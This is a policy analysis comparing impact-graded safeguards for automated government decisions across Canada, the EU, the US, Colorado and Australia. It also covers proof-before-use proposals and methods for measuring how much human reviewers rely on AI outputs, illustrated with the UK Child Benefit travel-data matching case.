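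Setting safeguards by a decision's impact has a basis in administrative law. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets rules for most of Canada's federal government, defines procedural fairness as a matter of degree, with the law requiring more of it when a decision is more significant and has a greater impact on rights and interests.

But an impact level is assigned to a whole system, while the harm from a wrong decision varies from person to person. Suppose an agency wrongly suspends €600 a month for 1,000 families and repays them after two months. For 900 families with savings, the suspension is a nuisance. The other 100 miss their rent, and some lose their homes. Given the same facts, an assessor who sets the level by the typical family's loss will call the impact moderate and reversible, while one who sets it by the losses of the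 worst-off families will call it severe.

### Which decisions Canada grades

Canada has graded federal systems by impact since 2019 and has published more about how it does this than most governments. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to any system that makes, or helps an official make, an administrative decision, which is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes systems that only show the official a score, a summary or a data match. It also includes systems that screen job applicants' CVs, and those that sort applications by complexity if the machine defined the criteria.

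The directive still applies when a human signs the decision, whereas a human signature can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The directive covers simple software that follows fixed rules as well as machine learning.

Systems that only apply clear criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18, are outside the scope because they don't replace human judgement. Marie's automatic stop doesn't belong in this group, even though "12 weeks abroad" is a clear rule, because inferring from a missing flight record that she is still in Spain takes judgement.

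Some institutions are exempt from the directive, whatever their systems do. One is the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit, so a Canadian claimant in Marie's position could not rely on the directive.

### How answers become an impact level

Departments work out the level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The current version has 65 questions about risk, and the answers add points in six areas.

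| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** |

The level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV (very high impact) anything higher. Under the directive's definitions, Level I decisions often have brief and reversible effects, and Level IV decisions often have permanent ones.

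The impact level depends slightly more on data than on impact. A system that draws on several databases can score higher than one that does the same harm with a single file. This is partly reasonable, because combining databases creates more chances for error, but it makes the level a poor measure of what a person stands to lose.

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as audit trails, bias testing and consultation. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77) may deduct 15% from its risk score. In one published Level II assessment from the Government of Canada, the deduction lowered the score from 54 to 46.

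The deduction can change the level. Suppose a system scores 95 points, or 56% of the current maximum, which puts it in Level III. The deduction lowers the score to about 81, or 48%, which puts it in Level II. Under the directive's 2023 text, a human has to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. Thorough record-keeping and consultation could therefore remove this requirement even though the decision does people as much harm as before.

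Under the secretariat's guidance, mitigation changes a project's level only if the department completes a new assessment. But departments must complete a second assessment before launch anyway.

It is harder to defend the instruction that a department should choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit. But it can understate the risk on the risk questions, because a department that hasn't found out whether a wrong decision is reversible gets the score for a reversible one.

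Levels from different years are also hard to compare because the designers of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool have repeatedly revised its criteria and scoring, as Kaye (2024) describes in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. An earlier version of the tool had 51 risk questions.

### Where reliance enters the score

Reliance makes up only a small part of the Canadian score. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how small. The department runs employment insurance, and new information about past earnings leads to about 300,000 requests a year to recalculate a claim. During the pandemic the number passed 1.7 million. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme could then close the claims where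 the model predicted no change and send the rest to officers.

The system scored 30 points on an older version of the questionnaire, which put it in Level I.

| Source of points | Points |
|---|---|
| Data, including personal information and links to other systems | 18 |
| Severity, duration and reversibility of effects | 7 |
| Partial automation | 2 |
| Consequence of not deploying the system | 2 |
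| Social assistance as the subject | 1 |

The department chose "partial automation" because the model supports officers, which is true for claims that an officer recalculates. But when the programme closes a claim as "no change", the output determines the result unless a random spot check selects the claim or the claimant asks about the file. Reliance for those claims is 3 on the three-level scale.

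The department acknowledged that the worst case is a person who is owed more money but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. It reported that the model correctly identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. If that means 90% of the claims marked as unchanged really are unchanged, closing 100,000 of them would result in 10,000 mistakes, leaving some claimants underpaid and others overpaid.

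At Level I, the department didn't have to notify anyone or ask an outside expert to review the model. An underpaid claimant could get the file recalculated on request, but had no particular reason to ask. More points for reliance would not necessarily have raised the level.

### What the Canadian levels require

The requirements at the two ends of the scale, in the 2023 text, differ mostly in what happens before a person receives a decision.

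| Protection | Level I | Level IV |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least two qualified experts, or publication of the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever people apply, plus published documentation |
| Explanation | A general explanation of common results, published online | An explanation to each person who is refused a benefit or service |
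| Human involvement | None required | Set points for human intervention, and a human makes the final decision |
| Recourse | Information about existing ways to challenge the decision | The same |
| Approval to operate | None | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Peer review and notice begin at Level II. The Government of Canada's (2025) peer review guide requires at least one expert at Levels II and III. From Level III, a human must make the final decision, and the department's most senior official must approve the system.

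The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes improved transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. Requirements for peer review and human involvement still increase with the impact level, and the duty to provide recourse is still the same at every level.

When the stakes are higher, Canada mainly requires more scrutiny of the system, whereas the table of minimum safeguards mostly adds ways to challenge the result. A Canadian who receives a wrong Level IV decision has whatever appeal the programme offered before it used AI.

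The rule about final decisions limits formal reliance on a system, but not how much officers rely on it in practice. Officer 31, who confirmed Marie's stop after four minutes, would satisfy it. The directive also requires a new assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. HMRC's software did much the same work after the payroll check moved, so a similar department could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to reassess.

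Departments have had trouble knowing how good each safeguard must be. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive recalled that people implementing it looked for the standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act uses a list rather than a questionnaire. Smuha (2025) describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. The Act bans some practices. The next tier is high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment, eligibility for public benefits, and the examination of visa and asylum applications.

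With a list of covered uses, deployers don't have to estimate harm, and they all reach the same answer. But the list also treats unequal cases alike, because it covers a tool that ranks candidates for a summer job as well as one that ranks candidates for a surgical post.

Article 6 lets some listed systems out if they pose no significant risk, which includes systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify in four ways:

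- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- it improves work that a human has finished, such as the wording of a letter
- it looks for departures from past decisions, such as unusual grading by a teacher, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- it prepares for an assessment, for example by translating a file.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its purpose is on the list. Profiling includes using personal data to predict how someone will behave, so a tool that gave visa applicants risk ratings would not be exempt even if it were described as preparation.

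Low reliance can take a system out of the high-risk category, but once a system is high-risk, the Act doesn't add duties as its output carries more weight in the decision. The provider also makes the assessment, based on what it intends the system to do. A provider may honestly describe a summary tool as preparation for a benefits officer, who then reads only the summary. The officer is then relying on the tool more than the provider intended, and the provider may never see it.

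The Act may not cover data matches like Marie's at all, because it applies only to AI systems, and a system that follows rules written entirely by people may not count as one. Canada's directive would treat such a match as an automated decision system, even if the EU's list didn't apply to it.

### Oversight, deployers' duties and explanations

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers need to be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, reject it and stop the system. The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

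For a benefit decision, it sets neither a minimum time per file nor a number of reviewers. That leaves much to the deployer. The EDPS notes that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on its design and how it works in practice.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, make sure they are relevant. If a listed system makes or helps to make a decision about someone, the deployer must tell that person it is using the system. This duty applies even when an official signs off on the decision, so it covers people whom the EU's and UK's rules on solely automated decisions don't.

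Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only for decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes the explanation as a step toward other rights, such as contesting the decision.

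Some common methods for generating explanations may be too unstable for that purpose. Sovrano and colleagues rated ten of them from 1 to 5 on stability, which means giving similar explanations for similar cases. Five scored 1, including LIME, which estimates what mattered by making small random changes to a case. With such a method, two claimants with almost identical files could receive different reasons and prepare different challenges. The ratings are judgements based on earlier research, so they can be used to rank the ten methods but not to determine whether an explanation satisfies Article 86.

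The July 2026 amendment postponed most of these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but left Article 86 in force. Until December 2027, a person can therefore ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role, but Article 26 does not require the deployer to reveal that it used one.

### Adding a test of influence

Some rules combine serious effects with a test of how much the AI contributed. They differ in how much influence they require.

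A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget sets requirements for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies using it must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and seek feedback from users and the public.

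A 2024 version of the memorandum also required agencies to notify people and let them opt out. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) observe that the 2025 version dropped both requirements but kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals. Someone who loses a federal benefit can therefore still appeal, but may never think to question the role an AI model played in that decision.

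Australia's Digital Transformation Agency instead asks whether AI "materially influenced" the action, and a recommendation to an official can be enough.

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect. The 2024 law covered systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in, a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. A substantial factor included any AI recommendation that someone used as a basis for the decision. The new law covers automated decision-making technology in consequential decisions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, it gives consumers rights to notice, correction and human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights, so consumers can't sue.

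"Principal basis" is a stricter test than "material influence". Suppose a housing office shows officials a score for the risk of unpaid rent, along with each applicant's payment history and references. The officials refuse 200 of 1,000 applicants. Without the score, they would have refused 190 of the same people and accepted the other ten. An auditor would hardly call the score a principal basis for the office's decisions, and might doubt that its influence was material, even though it determined the outcome for those ten applicants.

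Canada's wider test would cover the office as soon as it showed the score to an official, but it also requires departments to assess many systems that make no difference to anyone. An influence test avoids that work, but its result depends on whether someone applies it to the programme or to each refusal. Applying it to each refusal requires knowing what the official would have decided without the score.

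| Rule | What triggers protection | How reliance counts | What challenge follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A system that makes or supports a federal administrative decision; safeguards rise over four levels | Any contribution is enough for coverage; the type of automation adds a few points | Information about existing recourse, the same at every level |
| EU AI Act | A purpose on the high-risk list | A system without material influence can be exempt, unless it profiles people | An explanation on request, but no new right of appeal |
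| Colorado's 2026 law | A consequential decision about a consumer | The decision-maker must have used automated decision-making technology | Correction and human review, which the attorney general enforces |
| Australia's guidance | A legal or similarly significant effect | AI must have materially influenced the action | Notice of how to seek a review under existing law |
| US federal memorandum | A significant effect on rights or safety | The output must be a principal basis for the decision | Human review and an appeal or other remedy, but no required notice of AI use |

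None of these rules grades reliance and required contestability separately. Canada's rule has the finest grading but requires the same recourse at every level. Colorado's gives people the most definite way to challenge a decision but does not grade it.

### Duties that nobody outside government can invoke

A government can do everything its impact scheme requires and still give claimants no rule they can use to challenge a decision. Gaikwad and colleagues call what the state learns about its own systems procedural visibility. An inventory provides this by recording which systems an agency runs and who is responsible for them. Public contestability requires a rule that affected people can invoke themselves, both to find out about the AI and to contest the decision. The study's title borrows two Sanskrit terms from the economist Amartya Sen, who used *niti* for formal rules and institutions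 and *nyaya* for what people actually receive from them.

Researchers examined 49 documents on AI governance from 19 US states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of that state's AI council. For each rule, they asked who is affected, what harm the state tracks, where a person can complain and who has authority to correct the problem. A rule that specifies only the first two makes harm visible but gives people no way to contest the decision.

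North Carolina's policy requires state agencies to keep inventories and to notify people whom their AI may affect, but it disclaims any right that someone could enforce against the state. If an agency there stopped Marie's payments without telling her about the travel data, it would break the policy, but she couldn't use the policy to make it comply. She could still appeal the loss of the benefit through a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts. The study found no rule in effect that gave her a specific right to learn about the AI or to challenge its part in the decision.

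The state offers a stronger remedy to someone who appears in a realistic AI-made sexual image, who can sue for damages and for an order to destroy the image. Gaikwad and colleagues note that this harm has an intentional offender and an obvious victim. An error in a benefits system may have neither, although it can leave a family without its income. The stakes alone therefore did not determine which harms got an enforceable remedy first.

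Officials in North Carolina reply that an executive order can create an inventory quickly, but a right to sue needs a vote in the legislature. Some council members doubted that one general rule could suit every use of AI and expected existing regulators to write rules for their own areas. Others pointed to a shortage of staff. One said that the state's strategic roadmap contains recommendations, while the budget contains mandates.

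The plan, published in July 2026, has 25 recommendations, each with an owner and a date. A public feedback mechanism is due in December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions is due in March 2027, and staff to handle people's concerns are due by December 2027. The feedback mechanism would "measure public sentiment and improve tools based on input". That could help the state find faults, but it would not oblige anyone to reconsider a particular claim.

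Gaikwad and colleagues describe a risk that inventories and published plans will win public trust before any protection exists, and that legislators will then see no need to act. They have not shown that this has happened. Their test is whether people can learn from the new measures who can correct a decision and how to appeal, or whether officials cite the plan itself as proof of protection. The interviews included officials but no residents, and every state except North Carolina contributed only one report.

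As part of its response to criticism, Canada's government published a register of its AI systems in 2025, compiled partly from impact assessments. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that describes the register as offering visibility without contestability. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed measures more useful to claimants, under which departments would record complaints and staff overrides of a system, use these records to correct faults, and make recourse timely, effective and easy to access.

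Even so, the directive's 2023 text leaves the consequences of a breach to the Treasury Board, so a claimant who didn't receive a required notice depends on the government to discipline itself. It sometimes will, and Gaikwad and colleagues accept that duties on agencies can work without private rights. For example, a rule that a human must make the final decision can save someone's benefit even if that person doesn't know the rule exists. But they also cite a review of public records that could confirm compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 US federal AI requirements, so an unenforced duty is weak evidence that an agency has acted.

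The form of a rule also affects how long a protection lasts. The US government introduced a notice requirement in a 2024 memorandum and withdrew it in another a year later. Canada's executive can amend its directive without a vote in parliament. The EU's right to an explanation is harder to withdraw because it is in legislation, but EU legislators have delayed by 16 months the duty to tell people that AI is used in decisions about them.

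## Requiring proof that reliance is justified before the system is used

This approach requires a deployer to show, before it uses a system, that the output deserves the weight it will carry in the decision. If the deployer can't show this, it may not give the output that weight, however many appeals it offers. The other three approaches mainly determine what a deployer owes people once it uses a system.

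### Why critics distrust review and appeal

HMRC's travel match wrongly flagged some Child Benefit claimants. Even if HMRC had given all of them a warning, a careful review and a quick appeal, they would still have had to prove where they lived, and officials would have had to read the proof. Critics of graded safeguards would tell HMRC to improve the match or stop using it to suspend payments.

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the available evidence suggests that people are bad at the oversight these policies depend on. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because agencies and vendors can point to the official who signs off. Review after a decision leaves finding the errors to people the decision has already harmed.

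Penalties also come late. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) argue in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* that litigation may take years while the damage continues, and that companies can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. Withdrawing a system late can also cause harm. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, some users who had come to depend on it were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but a check before launch could have spared it from having to choose between leaving Replika available and distressing those users.

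Wang, Kapoor and colleagues examined systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They found 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and checked eight influential ones for seven flaws. One common flaw is a gap between what a developer wants to predict and what the data measure. Optum's ImpactPro, for example, used health care costs to estimate patients' medical needs, although people with poor access to care may have low costs even when they need a lot of care.

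Another case was the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that the tool scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Hundreds of US hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63, and patients whose sepsis it missed had no decision to appeal.

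Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate by default, unless the developer shows how the system avoids the seven flaws. They add that developers sell these systems as saving staff time, but a proper process for contesting decisions takes up much of the time saved. They chose the eight systems for their impact and had only partial evidence for some of the flaws, so their results don't show how often other systems fail.

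### Justification and public approval

Green would replace blanket rules on human oversight with a two-stage process. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm in the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could then adopt the algorithm only after democratic public review and approval.

Marie's agency would have to show how often its travel match is right, including for families near the Irish border. It would also have to test its officers, perhaps by giving them 200 old cases with known answers. If the officers missed most of the wrong matches, the agency couldn't cite their review as a reason to approve the system.

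Green also limits the algorithm's role according to how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Even an accurate system could therefore have only a small role in a decision that calls for a lot of judgement.

For companies, Malgieri and Pasquale propose a licence. A high-risk system would be unlawful until its provider had shown that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They suggest starting with the largest companies, for example by requiring proof of basic fairness, accuracy and validity once a system affects more than a million people. That threshold would leave out a fraud model that covers 50,000 households in one city.

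### How a deployer would prove its case

Suppose an employer wants to rank job applicants using a model trained on managers' ratings of current staff. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, offer questions for deciding whether a predictive tool like this suits its task. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* goes further by linking the answers to limits on how a tool is used. It proposes a Validity Case, which sets out the evidence for each claim that supports a decision.

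The employer begins by stating its claims, each of which needs its own evidence. It may claim that a high-scoring applicant would get good ratings from its managers, that the applicant would do good work, or that rejecting low scorers would improve recruitment.

The employer then tests that evidence for three kinds of validity:

- construct validity, or whether the output measures what the employer says it measures
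- internal validity, or whether the evidence supports the relationship the employer claims
- external validity, or whether the evidence applies to the people and setting in which the employer will use the model.

The ratings have problems with all three. They reflect a manager's habits and the tasks employees were given, as well as the quality of the employees' work. The employer also has ratings only for people it hired, so it knows little about the kinds of applicants it used to reject.

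The problem with internal validity is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose a place on a prominent project adds 0.5 points to someone's rating, and a degree from a famous university adds 0.1. Of the graduates from famous universities, 60% get such a project, compared with 20% of other staff. A model without data on projects would credit the degree with:

0.1 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.3 points

That is three times what the degree adds by itself. The model may still predict ratings well as long as managers assign projects the same way. But more ratings of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. To find it, the employer needs data on who got which project.

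Next, the employer compares benefits and harms, counting only the benefits its evidence supports. Accuracy alone isn't evidence that acting on a forecast will help. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a court sets higher bail for a defendant it expects to reoffend, and the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) similarly criticises developers' focus on isolated prediction tasks and calls for more attention to what happens when an organisation acts on the predictions.

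The comparison has to include the people who will use the output. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* cites an experiment with 1,298 participants, in which people helped by a language model identified medical conditions less accurately than people using their usual resources, although the models had done well when tested alone. The employer should also consider alternatives, such as interviews or a work-sample test, and validate them too. Otherwise it might reject a flawed model in favour of an interview that is no better.

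The result is a decision on permitted reliance, which is how much weight the evidence allows the output to carry.

| Finding | Response | Example for the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | Managers stop describing a low score as a lack of "diligence" |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is too weak | Find more evidence, narrow the use or wait | The employer doesn't reject anyone automatically |
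| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use and monitor it | For one type of job, a recruiter may consider the score alongside a work sample |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions | Low scorers turn out to work just as well, so the employer looks again at people it rejected |

Finally, the employer specifies when it must reconsider the permission and who can suspend the model. Reasons to reconsider would include a new version of the model and a change in how managers assign projects, which would alter what the ratings mean.

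The proposal allows separately authorised trials to collect evidence about a system before it is used, as long as the trials don't license disputed decisions against people. The employer could score all applicants, hide the scores from recruiters and later compare the scores with how well the people it hired did the work. It still wouldn't learn how the rejected applicants would have done. Nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would reach the same conclusion from the same Validity Case.

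### What UK and EU rules ask for now

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) combines an experiment with a study of what UK and EU rules require organisations to check. In the experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sorted 1,200 questions put to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight setups, varying details such as whether the prompt included examples. Accuracy against human coders' labels ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%.

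This similarity hid disagreements between setups on 24.3% of the questions. For example, five setups classified an MP's question about a refuge for women facing domestic violence as law and crime, while three classified it as social welfare. The setups could also agree on a doubtful answer. For 191 questions, all eight chose the same topic but the human coders chose another.

Choices about how to run the test also changed the results. When Yorke counted only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, the default setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. Yorke also tried a rule that sends any output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a human reviewer, which would have sent 0.9% of outputs under one setup and 41.0% under another. Part of this gap may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, because some setups made the model reason first and the score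 may not have reflected its final answer.

For the study of the rules, Yorke analysed 37 documents, 19 from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions, ranging from the AI Act to non-binding guidance. Yorke used AI tools to help classify the passages by who makes decisions, who does the testing, how organisations work together and who is accountable, and checked every entry against the documents.

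The UK and EU documents both call for testing and human oversight, but they don't consistently require organisations to report changing answers, shared errors or excluded cases. In the UK, public bodies mostly choose their own measures. One framework gives the example of reviewers finding more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set measures and thresholds in advance, but largely lets them choose both. Neither set of documents requires independent approval before a public body uses AI for ordinary classification.

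The study covers what the documents require, not whether organisations comply. No second researcher checked the coding, and the experiment used one task and an older model. Even so, the organisation that wants to use or sell a system often chooses both the test and the pass mark. Yorke accepts that different tasks need different tests, but wants organisations to justify their choices and keep a short record of the version they tested, the cases they excluded and what would trigger further action.

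### Uses that no safeguard could justify

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation, would ban some uses of AI regardless of safeguards. Its paper *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights*, written while the European Commission was still planning the AI Act, recommends starting with a human rights impact assessment overseen by a regulator or an independent expert. The assessment would cover whether the purpose is legitimate, whether the technology works and whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same result.

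ECNL proposes a permanent ban on systems that are inherently incompatible with fundamental rights, including risk assessment tools for criminal justice and facial recognition that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance. Systems with severe effects on rights would face a temporary ban and then a new assessment. Only the remaining systems would get one of at least five risk levels, each with safeguards that the developer or deployer must put in place before launch. If a risk is uncertain, ECNL would assume it is high, whereas Canada instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer on its questionnaire.

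Better evidence could justify lifting some bans but not others. The EU's AI Act prohibits inferring people's emotions from biometric data at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and its preamble cites scientific weaknesses in the technology. If those weaknesses were the only objection, better science could resolve it. The objection to mass surveillance would remain even if the technology improved, because a more accurate system would track people more effectively.

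A ban on criminal risk scores is harder to assess, because a judge without a score may still have to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Supporters of a ban can reply that a judge is supposed to consider the defendant as an individual, while a score depends on what other people did. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* shares this concern but accepts evidence about other people if the institution can justify its relevance to the individual. The two sides therefore disagree about whether such evidence could ever be good enough to help decide someone's freedom.

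### What proof in advance leaves open

Evidence about a population doesn't show that a decision about one person is right. About 39% of HMRC's closed cases ended without a finding that the claimant was eligible, compared with only 10% in Northern Ireland. Approving the system based on the UK average would have greatly overstated the value of the match for someone like Marie. Separate figures for Northern Ireland would have revealed the problem, but not which 82 of the 826 claimants there would end up without a finding of eligibility.

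Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that a generative AI system can meet general standards of accuracy without giving a user good grounds to rely on a particular output. They say the system should also indicate when it may be unreliable, let users check and contest the basis for an output, and avoid discounting the knowledge of the people affected. They do not offer a tested way to measure these principles, but the principles give deployers a reason to keep a way to challenge decisions even after a system has passed its tests.

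Evidence can also become outdated or fail to apply elsewhere. The Public Safety Assessment, a US tool that informs pretrial detention decisions, was developed using 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. According to Wang and colleagues, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common in some places that used the tool as in those cases, so its thresholds led to too many detentions. The system itself can also change. Yorke repeated part of the experiment five months later under the same model name and could not rule out that the model had changed.

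A third objection is that heavy entry requirements may produce paperwork instead of control. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) suggests that organisations under regulatory pressure add committees and reports, and spread authority so widely that nobody can act quickly. Meanwhile, outside vendors control the systems. For example, an ethics committee that can't veto a launch makes an organisation look well governed without giving it more control.

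Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it. HMRC's rollout fits part of it, since the travel match kept its formal approval after the payroll check had moved. Supporters of proof before use can reply that an approval should specify the checks it depends on and name someone who can suspend the system. A Validity Case is meant to do both, although a deployer could still fill one in carelessly.

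### A ceiling on reliance and a floor for safeguards

Permitted reliance can act as a ceiling on the reliance scale, while the table of minimum safeguards acts as a floor. Let p be the permitted reliance, from 0 (no use) to 3 (the output may determine the result). A deployer may then use a system only if both of these conditions hold:

- actual reliance is no higher than the evidence permits, so r ≤ p
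- every safeguard in S(r, c) is in place.

The values of p below are illustrative judgements.

| Decision | Actual reliance (r) | Permitted reliance (p) | Required contestability (c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested software allocates desks | 3 | 3 | 1 | Allowed with the safeguards in three cells |
| The ratings model ranks job applicants | 2 | 1 | 2 | Not allowed until the employer relies on it less or finds better evidence |
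| Travel data alone suspend Child Benefit | 3 | 1 | 3 | Not allowed, even with the safeguards in all nine cells |
| Software infers employees' emotions from their faces to assess their work | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 3 | Not allowed |

Adding an appeal to the travel match would help people correct mistakes, but it would not make the data better evidence of where they live, so p would stay at 1. HMRC could still use the match alongside payroll and school records. Even if the match became accurate enough to raise p to 3, claimants would still need an appeal, and HMRC would have to provide all nine cells of safeguards before it could suspend payments automatically.

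The more serious the decision, the stronger the evidence it requires and the less reliance any given evidence can justify. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* cites an evaluation of 100 emergency department visits in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential harm was low. A doctor who had examined the patient could reasonably use such a summary as a draft, but an insurer could not justify refusing a claim based on the summary alone.

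The safeguards can also show that the ceiling is too high. If most challenges from one region succeed, the deployer should lower p for that region while it investigates.

A deployer that sets its own ceiling has a reason to set it too high. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are disputed or the institution's incentives threaten a credible review. Green would require public approval for government algorithms generally. Either arrangement would also need to require deployers to report changes, such as HMRC moving its payroll check.

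## Can reliance be measured, and do human reviewers reduce it?

A deployer that rates its benefit stops at reliance 2 instead of 3 doesn't have to delay each stop until a person has considered the claimant's response, so someone outside the deployer needs a way to check the rating. Researchers can measure reliance fairly well in experiments, where they know the right answers. Agencies often don't know the right answers, and their officials work under pressures that most experiments leave out.

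### Recording a change of mind

In the standard test, a person judges a case alone, sees the AI output and then makes a final judgement. Schemmer and colleagues based a measure on this sequence in 2023. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe the four outcomes it distinguishes when the person's first judgement differs from the output:

- correct AI reliance, when a person who was wrong switches to a correct output
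- incorrect self-reliance, when a person who was wrong ignores a correct output
- correct self-reliance, when a person who was right rejects a wrong output
- over-reliance, when a person who was right switches to a wrong output.

Suppose an official reviews 200 closed benefit files and decides in each whether the claimant had moved abroad. The agency already knows the answers.

| First judgement | AI output | Final judgement | Files | Outcome |
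|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 120 | Can't tell |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | Can't tell |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 30 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 18 | Over-reliance |

In 40 files, the official was wrong at first and the AI output was right. The official switched to the output's answer in 30 of them, so relative AI reliance is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. In another 24 files, the official was right at first and the output was wrong. The official kept the original answer in 6 of them, so relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 24, or 25%. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both measures.

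This official accepts most good advice and most bad advice. The system's advice raised the number of files the official got right from 144 (72%) to 156 (78%). The system alone got 160 right (80%), so the official's review made its results slightly worse.

### Why agreement rates mislead

The official's final judgement matched the output in 184 of the 200 files, an agreement rate of 92%. A second official could make the same first judgements, have the same agreement rate and get 88% of the files right. Each official keeps a first judgement that differs from the output in 16 files, but the second does so only where the output is wrong. A third official might agree with the output 92% of the time without ever looking at it, because the official and the system apply the same rules to the same data.

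The range of possible results is wide. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider a system that is right 70% of the time and a person who follows 70% of its recommendations in yes-or-no decisions. The final decisions could be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which recommendations the person rejects. If the person can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, the expected accuracy is:

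0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

Relying more on a system can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time. A person who can't tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones would do better to follow it more often, and would reach 70% accuracy by following it every time. A person who can spot every error gets everything right by following only the 70% of recommendations that are correct, so following any more would add mistakes.

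Frequent overrides don't prove that review is good either. If a system is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who rejects more than 20% of its recommendations will do worse than the system alone. HMRC's travel match, by contrast, was right in at most 39% of closed cases, so an official who rejected every match would have been right more often than one who accepted every match.

### Disagreements between the measures

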